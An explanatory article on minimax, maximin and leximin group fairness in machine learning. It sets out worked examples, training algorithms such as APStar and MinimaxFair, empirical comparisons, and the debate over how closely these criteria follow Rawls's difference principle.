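# Minimax and Rawlsian group fairness in machine learning

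## What it means to judge a model by its worst-served group

Minimax group fairness is a criterion for choosing between predictive models, such as programs that transcribe speech, estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan or flag intensive care patients at risk of dying. It matters when a model makes more mistakes on some groups of people than on others, whether the groups are divided by race, age, accent or some other trait. The criterion rates each model by its performance on the group it serves worst, and the model with the highest rating is the best. Standard training instead minimizes the average error over everybody, and most other fairness measures treat a gap between groups as the fault to correct. Researchers often trace the minimax idea to the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society arranges its inequalities for the greatest benefit of its least advantaged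 members.

Minimax rules were already familiar in scheduling, clustering and the division of goods before researchers applied them to fair machine learning. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to groups that the training data do not identify, and *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) addressed the same problem. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) and *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021, first posted in November 2020) dealt with known groups. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) then extended the criterion beyond the worst-served group.

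### How a low average can hide a badly served group

Training a model means adjusting it until its loss on a set of examples is as small as possible. The loss is a number for how wrong a prediction is. In the simplest case it is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, so that the average loss is just the error rate. Write $L_k(h)$ for the group loss of model $h$ on group $k$, meaning its average loss over the members of that group. If the groups do not overlap and group $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the examples, the average loss over everybody is

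$$L(h) = \sum_k p_k\, L_k(h).$$

Average-loss training, or empirical risk minimization, looks for the model with the smallest average loss $L(h)$. Each group's loss is weighted by the group's size, so a group that supplies a tenth of the examples gets a tenth of the weight. Hashimoto and colleagues call the resulting combination of a low average loss and a high loss for some small group "representation disparity". Their main example is a speech recognizer that has high overall accuracy but makes many errors on minority accents, and they cite earlier findings of the same pattern in face recognition, language identification and video captioning.

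In a hypothetical example, a speech recognizer has a large group of users (70 per cent), a middle group (20 per cent) and a small group (10 per cent). Its developers can choose one of four finished models but cannot mix them.

| Model | Large group (70%) | Middle group (20%) | Small group (10%) | Average loss | Highest group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.150 | 0.40 |
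| M2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.195 | 0.30 |
| M3 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.200 | 0.30 |
| M4 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.320 | 0.32 |

M1 has the lowest average loss, 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.15, but it errs four times as often on the small group as on the large one. Switching from M1 to M3 would cut the small group's loss by 0.10, which lowers the average by only 0.01. The large group's loss would rise by 0.08, which adds 0.056 to the average, and the middle group's would rise by 0.02, which adds 0.004. The switch would therefore raise the average loss by 0.05, so M3 is clearly worse by that measure.

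Helping one group can hurt another because a model gives one answer to a given input, while the groups may need different answers. Hashimoto and colleagues give a simple example. Every user belongs to one of two groups, the correct value is −1 for one group and +1 for the other, and the model must output one number for everyone. If the loss is the absolute error and the groups are the same size, 0 is among the outputs with the lowest average loss, and it treats both groups alike. If one group is even slightly larger, the best output is that group's value, which gives the larger group a loss of 0 and the smaller group a loss of 2.

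The groups' interests do not always conflict. Martinez and colleagues show, for two common loss functions, that with unlimited data a flexible enough model can reach the lowest possible loss for every group at once if the outcome depends on the input in the same way in every group. Such a model can also come close to this if a person's group can be predicted almost perfectly from the input.

One could also train a separate model for each group. In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana and colleagues object that this works only if the groups are disjoint, whereas people have a race, a gender and an age all at once. Using separate models also requires group membership as an input to each prediction, which the law sometimes forbids, and prevents a small group's model from learning from the more plentiful data on the others.

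### Equality between groups

The more usual remedy for a neglected group is to require equality. Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, asks whether fairness should mean an equal chance of some benefit for everyone, or the least harm to the least advantaged. Parity metrics, which require some quantity to be equal across groups, fall on the equality side. Three of them come up constantly:

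- Equal error rates: the model is wrong equally often in every group.
- Equalized odds: the true positive rate and the false positive rate are each the same in every group.
- Demographic parity: the share of favourable decisions is the same in every group.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, partly because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity. They point out that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor when the groups repay at different rates, while equalized odds always permits one.

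A model can satisfy one parity metric and badly fail another. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the news site ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS had roughly equal error rates for black and white defendants, but wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often. Any method that relies on group losses, including minimax, can miss such a disparity if the loss counts every mistake as 1, because that loss gives the same weight to false positives and false negatives.

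The table of four models contains only losses, so equal error rates is the only parity metric we can check. M4 satisfies it exactly, with a loss of 0.32 for each group. But M2 and M3 both have a lower loss than M4 for all three groups. The small group, which equality might have been meant to help, has a loss of 0.30 under either of them. Preferring M4 to M2 or M3 is levelling down, which means achieving equality by making some groups worse off and none better.

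One model Pareto-dominates another if no group has a higher loss under it and at least one group has a lower loss. M2 and M3 each dominate M4. No available model dominates M1, M2 or M3, so these three are Pareto-efficient. Martinez and colleagues describe an efficient model as one that does "no unnecessary harm", because lowering one group's loss any further would raise another's.

But efficiency alone is a weak test. M1 is efficient even though the small group's loss is 0.40, because every alternative raises at least one group's loss. The example uses numbers that make equal losses wasteful, so it doesn't show that they always are. If an efficient model has equal losses across groups, it is also a minimax choice.

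### The minimax rule and its ties

Minimax group fairness chooses a model that attains

$$\min_h \; \max_k \; L_k(h).$$

The formula selects the model whose highest group loss is lowest. The highest group losses for M1 to M4 are 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.32, so M2 and M3 tie. The formula does not include the shares $p_k$, so a group of a hundred people counts as much as a group of a million. If the quantity is a benefit, such as accuracy, the same rule becomes maximin, which selects the model whose smallest group benefit is largest. Lahoti and colleagues define their goal in this form, then rewrite it in terms of loss because losses are easier to train on.

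In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana and colleagues also let $h$ be a randomized model, which is a probability distribution over models from which the system draws one for each prediction. Randomized models would not change the lowest achievable worst loss in the example, because putting any weight on M1 or M4 raises the small group's loss above 0.30.

M2 and M3 remain tied, since each has a highest loss of 0.30. M2 is better for the large group (0.15 against 0.18) and M3 is better for the middle group (0.22 against 0.30), so neither dominates the other. Martinez and colleagues apply minimax only to Pareto-efficient models, but this does not break the tie, because M2 and M3 are both efficient. Their condition does rule out ties with inefficient models. For example, plain minimax would accept a fifth model with losses of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30, because its highest loss is also 0.30, although M2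 is at least as good for every group and better for the large one.

One way to decide between M2 and M3 is to compare their average losses. Diana and colleagues put a ceiling $\gamma$ on every group's loss and minimize the average loss among the models that meet it. With the ceiling at 0.30, the lowest value any model can meet, this method selects M2, whose average loss is 0.195, compared with 0.200 for M3. Developers can also raise the ceiling on purpose, accepting weaker protection in return for a lower average loss. At 0.40, M1 also meets the ceiling and is selected because its average loss is the lowest.

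*Lexicographically Fair Learning* objects to this tie-break. Diana and colleagues argue there that if concern for the disadvantaged was the reason for minimax, it is odd to abandon that concern once one group's loss is settled. They propose leximin instead, which compares the worst-off groups first, then the second worst-off if those tie, then the third, and so on. From highest to lowest, the group losses are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.15 for M2, and 0.30, 0.22 and 0.18 for M3. The highest losses tie, so leximin chooses M3 because its second-highest loss is lower.

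Applied to group losses, leximin goes by the name of lexifairness, and its exact definition is recursive. Let $L_{(j)}(h)$ be the $j$-th highest group loss of model $h$, and let $H_0$ be the set of all available models. Then for $j = 1, 2, \ldots$

$$\gamma_j = \min_{h \in H_{j-1}} L_{(j)}(h), \qquad H_j = \{\, h \in H_{j-1} : L_{(j)}(h) = \gamma_j \,\}.$$

Each round keeps only the models that do best at the current rank, and minimax is only the first round. In the example, $\gamma_1$ is 0.30 and $H_1$ contains M2 and M3; $\gamma_2$ is 0.22 and $H_2$ contains only M3.

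Among a thousand users who each make one request, M3 makes 16 fewer errors than M2 in the middle group and 21 more in the large group. Breaking the tie by average loss therefore selects M2, which makes five fewer errors overall, while leximin selects M3 because the recognizer already serves the middle group less well than the large one.

### Where leximin comes from

Rawls's difference principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), holds that social and economic inequalities must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls ranks it below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. He measures advantage by "primary goods" such as income, wealth and opportunities, rather than by utility. Hashimoto and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning by treating predictive accuracy as a resource to allocate.

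Leximin comes from social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how to turn individuals' preferences or welfare into a ranking for society as a whole. According to Gilardone (2011), in *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, the economist Amartya Sen met Rawls through a course on social justice that they taught with Kenneth Arrow at Harvard in 1968. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, credit Sen with defining the leximin principle in relation to Rawls's work. Gilardone notes that the short name "leximin" came later, in a 1976 paper by Sen.

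Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, point to Rawls's "lexical difference principle", meant for cases in which a change leaves the worst-off unaffected. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, ranks states of affairs by the utility of the worst-off person, then by that of the second worst-off. He remarks that people often attribute this utility-based criterion to Rawls, although Rawls himself used primary goods.

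Economists also worked out what one has to believe to accept leximin. D'Aspremont and Gevers, building on a theorem by Peter Hammond, derive it from four conditions. Three are fairly mild: the ranking of two options depends only on how people fare under those two; an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher; and it makes no difference which person occupies which position. The fourth is more demanding. It says that if two options differ only for two people, and the same person is the worse off of the two under both, then the option that is better for that person ranks higher, regardless of how much each stands to gain or lose.

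If we replace persons with groups, this is the choice between M2 and M3. The small group's loss is 0.30 under both, and the middle group does worse than the large group under both, so the fourth condition selects M3. It would do so even if the middle group gained only a hundredth of what the large group gave up. D'Aspremont and Gevers call the condition extremist, and note that this is clearest when the worst-off individual's interests conflict with everyone else's, because under their assumptions that individual always prevails.

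## Minimizing the worst loss compared with equalizing losses

A developer can choose between four finished speech recognizers by comparing their group losses. During training, there are too many possible models to compare this way, and ordinary training software can only minimize an average. In the main methods for known groups, the developer therefore changes each group's weight in that average, retrains the model, measures the new group losses and repeats.

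### Searching for the right weights

Suppose each group $k$ gets a positive weight $\mu_k$, with the weights adding up to 1, and training minimizes

$$\sum_k \mu_k\, L_k(h).$$

The resulting model is always Pareto-efficient, because a model that was better for one group and worse for none would have a lower weighted sum. Martinez and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, every efficient model also minimizes the weighted sum for some choice of weights. A convex loss, such as squared error, is sufficient if blending the predictions of any two available models gives another available model. A developer can then find the minimax model by finding its weights.

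Average-loss training weights each group by its share of the data. Balanced sampling, a common remedy, draws equally many examples from every group, which makes the weights equal. Neither reliably gives the minimax model, because a group of any size may have a high loss if its outcomes are hard to predict. Martinez and colleagues' algorithm, APStar, instead searches for the weights. In each round, it shifts some weight towards every group whose loss is at least as high as the lowest worst-group loss found so far, then retrains the model. It keeps the new model if the highest group loss is the lowest so far. The shifts get smaller from round to round but can grow again after an improvement.

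APStar requires people's group labels during training, but the finished model does not need them to make predictions. Martinez and colleagues could therefore use groups that nobody could know in advance. In their main test, they predicted from the words in clinical notes whether intensive care patients at a Boston hospital would die. They divided the patients by age (adult or senior), ethnicity (white or nonwhite) and whether the patient died. The eight groups ranged from 0.4 to 57 per cent of the data.

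| Training method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on worst-served group | Gap between best- and worst-served groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Balanced sampling | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
| Minimax (APStar) | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| Minimax, then adjusted towards equality | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

Among patients who died, accuracy is the share of deaths that the model predicted, and it was low under standard training. Balanced sampling produced most of the improvement. APStar raised accuracy for the worst-off group by another 5.8 points but lowered overall accuracy by 3.2 points. The last row shows the minimax model after a correction meant to equalize accuracy. The correction narrowed the gap by 5.7 points and lowered overall accuracy by 3.8 points, but it did not improve accuracy for the worst-off group.

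The gains were much smaller when the groups did not depend on the outcome. On the Adult data, where the task is to predict whether a person has a high income, Martinez and colleagues divided people by sex. With logistic regression, a simple linear method, accuracy for men (the group with lower accuracy) rose from 80.5 to 81.0 per cent, and accuracy for women fell from 92.3 to 91.9. These differences are about as large as the variation between random splits of the data.

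### Training as a game

In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana and colleagues treat the search for weights as a game between two parts of a program, a learner and a regulator. Their algorithm, MinimaxFair, starts with weights $\lambda_k$ equal to the groups' shares of the data. In round $t$ the learner trains the model $h_t$ that minimizes the weighted sum of group losses. The regulator then raises the weights of the groups that did badly:

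$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \lambda_k \, e^{\eta L_k(h_t)},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A group with a persistently high loss gains weight exponentially relative to the others. After $T$ rounds the program outputs a randomized model that picks one of $h_1, \ldots, h_T$ with equal probability for each prediction.

The mixture works because neither player can do much better. Let $v$ be the lowest worst-group loss that any randomized model can reach, and let $w_{t,k}$ be the weights in round $t$, rescaled to add up to 1. Then

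$$\max_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} L_k(h_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_k w_{t,k}\,L_k(h_t) + \varepsilon \;\le\; v + \varepsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the mixture's highest group loss. The first inequality follows from a known property of exponential updating, which is that over enough rounds the regulator does almost as well as if it had put all the weight on the mixture's worst-served group from the start. The second holds because the learner's model has the lowest weighted loss in each round, so its loss cannot exceed the minimax model's weighted loss, which is an average of group losses no greater than $v$.

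For losses between 0 and 1 and $K$ groups, $T = \ln K / (2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds are enough to reach a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. With four groups and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is about 277 rounds, each of which trains a model from scratch. Doubling the number of groups to eight raises this only to about 416, but halving the tolerance quadruples it. In *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020) avoid the repeated retraining by updating a single model at each step with an example from whichever group is currently worst off. They prove how fast this converges for convex problems.

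Diana and colleagues also give an algorithm for the version of the problem that caps every group's loss at $\gamma$. The learner minimizes $\sum_k (p_k + \lambda_k) L_k(h)$, so a group's weight never falls below the weight set by its size. The extra weight $\lambda_k$ starts at zero, grows while the group's loss is above $\gamma$, and shrinks back towards zero while it is below. This algorithm's guarantee is far weaker. In the example with four groups, the worst-case bound on the number of rounds is more than 16 million.

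Both guarantees assume that the learner always finds the best model for the current weights. Linear regression meets this assumption, but classification generally does not. No efficient method directly minimizes the number of mistakes, so programs minimize a smoother substitute. Diana and colleagues call their algorithm a "principled heuristic" in such cases.

### Why equal losses cannot be better for any group

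Suppose a model $h_{eq}$ has the same loss $c$ for every group, and $h_{mm}$ is a minimax model from the same set of available models. The highest group loss of $h_{eq}$ is $c$, so $c$ cannot be below the minimax value $v$. No group's loss under $h_{mm}$ is above $v$. Hence, for every group $k$,

$$L_k(h_{mm}) \;\le\; v \;\le\; c \;=\; L_k(h_{eq}).$$

The minimax model therefore weakly dominates every equal-loss model, so no group does better under equality. Martinez and colleagues add that someone who still wants equal losses should start from the minimax model and make the predictions for the better-served groups worse until every group's loss is $v$. The result is at least as good as any equal-loss model in the original set.

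The proof does not show how much equalizing losses increases error, so Diana and colleagues measured this on two datasets. The first contains hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups. Equalizing the errors raised those for winter and autumn to the minimax value and left those for the other two seasons unchanged. The second was the COMPAS data on reoffending, with groups defined by race and by sex at the same time. Group error rates were between about 0.295 and 0.325 for the minimax model and between 0.38 and 0.39 for the equalized model, which was therefore worse for every group, including those that had been worst off.

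The COMPAS result probably overstates how much equality itself raises the error. Worsening the predictions for the better-served groups, as Martinez and colleagues describe, would have equalized the errors at about 0.325. The error rose further, to 0.38 or more, because equality had to be reached with a restricted type of linear model. Both comparisons also use the models' training data. On new data, a small group's loss may differ considerably from its training loss, and the inequality could then fail to hold.

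With only two groups, the efficient model with the lowest worst loss also has the smallest gap if the efficient models form a continuous curve, as they do when developers can mix models at random. Moving along the curve lowers one group's loss and raises the other's, so helping the worse-off group narrows the gap until the losses meet or no further help is possible. With three groups, the two aims can conflict even among efficient models. For example, one model might have losses of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and another 0.31, 0.12 and 0.14. The second has a smaller gap (0.19 against 0.20) but a slightly higher loss for the worst-off group.

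The proof applies only to models with equal losses across groups. It does not show that a minimax model dominates one that satisfies demographic parity, which ignores errors, or one that satisfies equalized odds. For example, a model that satisfies equalized odds could have a false positive rate of 0.05 and a false negative rate of 0.40 in every group. Minimax training over groups that also depend on the outcome might bring all of these rates to 0.25. Neither model would then dominate the other, because the minimax model would have fewer false negatives but more false positives.

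Applying minimax to false positives alone does not help, because a model that never predicts a positive has a false positive rate of zero in every group. It is more useful to minimize overall error while capping every group's false positive rate. On the COMPAS data, Diana and colleagues found that the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in its worst group. Capping that rate at 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39, and forcing it to zero gave 0.44.

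### The levelling-down argument

Critics of parity metrics draw a general lesson from cases like the bicycle data. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many current fairness measures achieve equality by degrading performance. The philosopher Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, turns the complaint into an argument that one can set out as follows:

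1. Equalizing accuracy between groups sometimes makes people in one group worse off and nobody better off.
2. A change of that kind is not an improvement in any respect.
3. If unequal accuracy were bad in itself, the change would be an improvement in at least one respect.
4. Therefore unequal accuracy is not bad in itself.

Thomsen gives the example of a program that tells malignant tumours from benign ones with 99 per cent accuracy for a majority and 95 per cent for a minority. If nobody can improve accuracy for the minority, the only way to equalize accuracy is to misdiagnose more of the majority. Thomsen argues similarly against demographic parity, which would require wrong diagnoses whenever malignant tumours are more common in one group than in the other.

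Levelling down is possible only if the model affects the total benefit available. Thomsen contrasts the hospital with a university that ranks applicants for exactly 100 places. If re-ranking takes a place from one applicant, another applicant gains it. In such cases minimax and parity can recommend the same thing. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a software toolkit for fairness, considers a clinic that can offer follow-up appointments to at most 40 per cent of its patients. If the clinic wants the highest possible recall (the share of real cases it catches) in the group where recall is lowest, it can keep transferring appointments to that group from a better-served one until recall is equal.

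Some gains and losses may also appear only later, because decisions change the people who apply next time. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) models a lender that weighs its own loss against fairness to two groups of applicants. In this model, reducing the worse-off group's burden never lowers either group's acceptance rate, while closing the gap between the groups may lower the advantaged group's. Under the worst-group aim, putting more weight on fairness can eventually benefit the lender too, if accepting borderline applicants from the disadvantaged group leaves them less costly to the lender than rejecting them would. Closing the gap has the same effect only if the lender also gains more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged one. The model is simple, with a single score per applicant, but it suggests that the two aims can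 still differ in these ways once populations respond to decisions.

Some egalitarians deny the second premise. They hold that levelling down makes things better in one respect, equality, even when it makes them worse overall. Thomsen replies that these philosophers care about how good people's whole lives are, and that accuracy is a poor proxy for that. Parity metrics are also symmetrical, so if a program were more accurate for an already disadvantaged group, equal accuracy could require making it less accurate for them, which would increase inequality between lives. I see no easy way for someone who defends parity on egalitarian grounds alone to answer this objection.

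An egalitarian could instead say that institutions have a duty to treat people equally, whatever the effect on outcomes. The egalitarian then doesn't have to claim that anything has improved, but still has to explain why a hospital would have any reason to misdiagnose more patients.

One can accept this whole argument and still defend parity metrics as a way to diagnose problems. A gap in accuracy may be bad because of its cause, such as careless data collection or measurements that suit one group better than another. Measuring the gap can help to find that cause, whereas equalizing accuracy would hide the symptom. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell likewise regard gaps as useful for diagnosis. Minimax needs to be supplemented in this way because it takes the data and the available models as given. A minimax model with a large remaining gap may be the best that anyone can train now, but better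 inputs or more examples could later help the worst-served group.

Biased labels are a harder problem for minimax. Martinez and colleagues assume that the recorded outcomes are trustworthy. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents' arrest records overstate their share of crime, and a model can achieve a low loss on those residents by reproducing the overstatement. Equal error rates and equalized odds have the same weakness, since they also compare predictions with the recorded outcomes. Demographic parity does not use those outcomes, which is one reason to consult it when the labels may be biased, despite its faults.

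### When worst-group training gains nothing

Minimax training takes more computation than standard training and often makes no difference. Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) prove in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* that minimizing average loss already gives a minimax model under two conditions: the input reveals each person's group, and the set of available models can use one predictor for one group and another for the rest. If the model with the lowest average loss were not the best possible for some group, replacing its predictor for that group and leaving the others unchanged would lower the average further, which is a contradiction. The model is therefore best for every group, which makes it both minimax and leximin.

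In the extreme case where a neural network fits its training data perfectly, every group's training loss is zero, so there is no worst loss to reduce or gap to close. Differences between groups appear only on new data. Delaney and colleagues show this for a parity method. A decision tree trained on the Adult data had perfect accuracy and no gap in true positive rates on the training examples, but a gap of 8.8 points on new ones. They therefore adjust models on data held back from training.

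Singh and colleagues compared standard training with MinimaxFair on 36 combinations of dataset and grouping, using five types of model with each person's group as an input. For all five types, standard training's accuracy on new data for the worst-served group was on average at most one percentage point lower than minimax training's. When they instead measured the quality of the predicted probabilities, they could not rule out that standard training was meaningfully worse for logistic regression or decision trees. The comparison may also be biased toward standard training, since the minimax versions of the neural networks sometimes did much worse, possibly because the optimization failed. But Singh and colleagues cite several other research groups that also found little or no benefit with neural networks, and Delaney and colleagues cite a medical imaging benchmark in which leading fairness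 methods did not significantly improve on standard training.

Groups that depend on the outcome are the main exception. The proof does not apply to them because an input that fully revealed the group would also reveal the outcome, leaving nothing to predict. This explains why the intensive care results were much more striking than the income results. Delaney and colleagues found the same contrast within the Adult data when they divided people by both sex and actual income. Minimax training raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 59.6 per cent with standard training to 77.9 per cent, while overall accuracy fell from 86.6 to 84.1 per cent. Their own toolkit, which adjusts each group's cut-off for a positive decision without changing the trained model, did slightly better, with 80.5 per cent for the worst-served group and 84.6 per cent overall.

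## From minimax to leximin, and how much of Rawls is in it

Minimax minimises the highest group loss but does not require the other groups' losses to be as low as possible. Suppose one group's outcomes are so hard to predict that its error rate cannot fall below 30 per cent, and that the model can treat the other groups separately. A model with a 30 per cent error rate on every group is then minimax, even if another model could reduce the other groups' error rates to 5 per cent. Leximin rules out the first model because it also minimises the second-highest loss once the highest is as low as possible.

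Diana and colleagues call a model lexifair up to level $\ell$ if it satisfies the first $\ell$ steps of their recursive definition, so minimax fairness is level 1.

### How a tiny error changes the answer

Each round of the definition depends on the exact results of earlier rounds, which developers never have, because training finds only approximate minima and losses on a sample differ from losses in the population. Diana and colleagues show with a three-group example how much a small error can matter. In it, the developer can choose $h_1$, $h_2$ or any random mixture of them, and $\alpha$ is a small positive number.

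| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 0.5 + 2α | 0 | 0.5 |
| Even mixture | 0.5 + α | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The minimax value is 0.5, and only $h_1$ reaches it, because any weight on $h_2$ pushes group 1's loss above 0.5. Leximin therefore selects $h_1$. But if the developer overestimates the minimax value by $\alpha$, mixtures that use $h_2$ up to half the time also meet the ceiling. To minimize the second-highest loss, the next round chooses the even mixture, which lowers that loss from 0.5 to 0.25 but raises the lowest group loss from 0 to 0.25, however small $\alpha$ is.

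The even mixture does not meet an obvious definition of approximate lexifairness, which requires each ranked loss to be within $\alpha$ of its exact value. Its lowest loss is 0.25 instead of 0, although the developer followed the leximin procedure and made only one error of size $\alpha$. For the same reason, the exact leximin model for a training sample may treat the groups very differently from the exact leximin model for the population.

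The mixture is not obviously the worse choice. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, choosing $h_1$ over the mixture means one fewer error for group 1 in every thousand predictions, 250 more for group 2, and 250 fewer for group 3, although group 3 was already no worse off than group 2 under the mixture. The instability comes from the absolute priority that leximin gives to the worst-off group, a feature that d'Aspremont and Gevers called extremist.

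### Limiting the sums of losses

Diana and colleagues respond by accepting more models. Roughly, they call a model approximately lexifair if it would pass every round for at least one set of errors no larger than $\alpha$. Both $h_1$ and the even mixture qualify.

They also had to make the problem computable. Efficient training methods need convex constraints, meaning that a mixture of two acceptable models must be acceptable too. This holds for a limit on the highest loss but not for one on the second-highest. For example, if one model has losses of 0.5 and 0 for two groups and another has 0 and 0.5, the second-highest loss is 0 for both models but 0.25 for an even mixture.

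Diana and colleagues therefore limit sums of losses. At level $j$, their program minimizes

$$\max_{|S| = j} \; \sum_{k \in S} L_k(h),$$

the largest total loss of any $j$ groups, among the models that meet the limits from earlier levels. In the two-group example, every mixture has a total of 0.5, so mixing no longer violates the limit.

If every round is exact, this method selects the same models as the original definition. The $j$ groups with the largest total loss are the $j$ with the highest individual losses. Earlier rounds have fixed the top $j-1$ losses, so the only way to lower the total is to lower the $j$-th. Diana and colleagues leave open how the two definitions relate once they allow for errors.

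With 20 groups, there are more than a million sets of groups to limit. The program can find the most violated limit by sorting the group losses, without listing every set. For each level, it runs a game like MinimaxFair's, except that an auditor puts all its weight on the groups in the most violated limit. The program then carries the resulting limits forward to the next level.

For convex problems such as linear and logistic regression, this provably finds an approximately lexifair model in polynomial time. For classification, the proof assumes, as MinimaxFair's does, that the program can find the best model for any weights. The guarantee also requires far more rounds than anyone could run. With 1,000 examples, a smallest group of 100 and a tolerance of 0.05, the formula for classification gives about five trillion rounds for the first level alone. A developer would have to stop much sooner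 and give up the guarantee.

A further theorem covers new data. Suppose that, for every group and every available model, the training loss is within $\beta$ of the true loss. A model that is approximately lexifair on the training data, with tolerance $\alpha$ up to level $\ell$, is then approximately lexifair in the population with tolerance $\alpha + 2\ell\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.01$ and four levels, the tolerance grows to 0.13. Small groups make $\beta$ larger because their average losses are noisier. The theorem doesn't determine each group's loss. In the three-group example, both $h_1$ and the even mixture count as approximately lexifair, so group 2's loss could be 0.5 or 0.25.

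### Is the difference principle leximin?

Economists linked both maximin and leximin to Rawls early on. Sen (1974), discussing how to divide a cake, describes them as two versions of a Rawlsian rule. Some fairness researchers make the same connection. For example, the subtitle of *MinMax fairness* (Barsotti and Koçer, 2022) describes a move from Rawls's theory of justice to a solution for algorithmic bias.

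*Who are the least advantaged?* (Tungodden and Vallentyne, 2006) argues that Rawls did not intend leximin. It cites a passage of *A Theory of Justice* in which Rawls calls the difference principle a "limited aggregative principle" and denies that the least advantaged are literally the worst-off individual. Rawls had in mind a larger group, such as everyone with less than half the median income and wealth. Gains to some members of this group can outweigh losses to others, but the group as a whole has absolute priority over people who are better off.

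This objection applies more strongly to leximin between individuals than to lexifairness, because a group loss is already an average over many people. Rawls's own "lexical difference principle", as Shenoy and Martin describe it, also compares the prospects of a representative person from each social class, starting with the worst-off class. Lexifairness has the same form, but uses group losses instead of prospects.

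But Rawls's aggregation could also allow trade-offs between several badly served groups. In the three-group example, groups 1 and 2 both have a loss of 0.5 under $h_1$ and could together count as the least advantaged. The even mixture would then be better than $h_1$, because group 2's loss falls much more than group 1's rises.

Tungodden and Vallentyne show that the room for such trade-offs depends on who counts as least advantaged. Suppose the least advantaged are everyone with less than the average benefit, and compare two ways of distributing benefits among three people: 1, 2 and 12 (average 5), or 1, 3 and 5 (average 3). One aggregative rule adds up everyone's benefits, counting each only up to the average. The total is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 for the first distribution and 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 for the second, so the rule ranks the first higher. Yet only the first two people are below average in either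 distribution, and the second distribution is better for one of them and no worse for the other. The rule therefore violates the priority of the least advantaged.

Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that, for a broad class of relative definitions of the least advantaged, including this one, an option that is worse for the worst-off position can never be more just, as long as the ranking contains no cycles. Substantial aggregation remains possible if the cut-off depends on the lowest benefit level, for example if the least advantaged are everyone with less than twice that level. Someone who rejects leximin on Rawls's behalf may therefore end up close to it unless they choose the definition carefully.

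### One model and a whole society

Minimax group fairness also differs from Rawls in what it evaluates. Rawls's principles apply to the basic structure of society, which, according to the Prindle Institute (2026), consists of the political constitution, the judiciary, property law, the economy and the family. The difference principle compares the primary goods that people in different social positions can expect over a lifetime. A model's error rate has at most a small influence on those expectations.

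The group for which a model is least accurate may not be disadvantaged. In the income data, the model from standard training was less accurate for men than for women, so minimax training slightly improved accuracy for men and reduced it for women. Errors can also benefit the people they concern, as when a lender overestimates an applicant's ability to repay.

Rawls's argument for maximin does not apply easily to machine learning either. He thought maximin suited the choice of principles for a society because people would make that choice once, without knowing the probabilities, and some outcomes would be intolerable. He did not recommend it for uncertain choices in general. Developers can usually estimate a model's error rates and replace the model if it performs badly, although some errors, such as a missed cancer, are irreversible for the person affected.

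A defender could reply that an algorithm resembles an institution in some ways. *Transparency as design publicity* points out that Rawls judges institutions by their general tendencies rather than by each decision they produce, and proposes assessing algorithms' performance similarly. This is a good reason to look at average results instead of individual mistakes, but it does not show that each algorithm should satisfy the difference principle, which Rawls applies to economic institutions as a whole, including taxation.

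Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, raises a related problem. Even if every separate system satisfies the difference principle, society as a whole may not. Suppose a hospital screens every patient with one program for skin cancer and another for heart disease, and a mistake by either is equally harmful. The hospital can choose between two models for each program:

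| Program | Model | Loss for younger patients | Loss for older patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | Even | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Skin cancer | Uneven | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Heart disease | Even | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Heart disease | Uneven | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Minimax and leximin both select the even model for each program, since 0.28 is lower than 0.30. Each patient can then expect 0.56 mistakes, compared with 0.40 if the hospital chose both uneven models. Applying either rule twice therefore makes everyone worse off.

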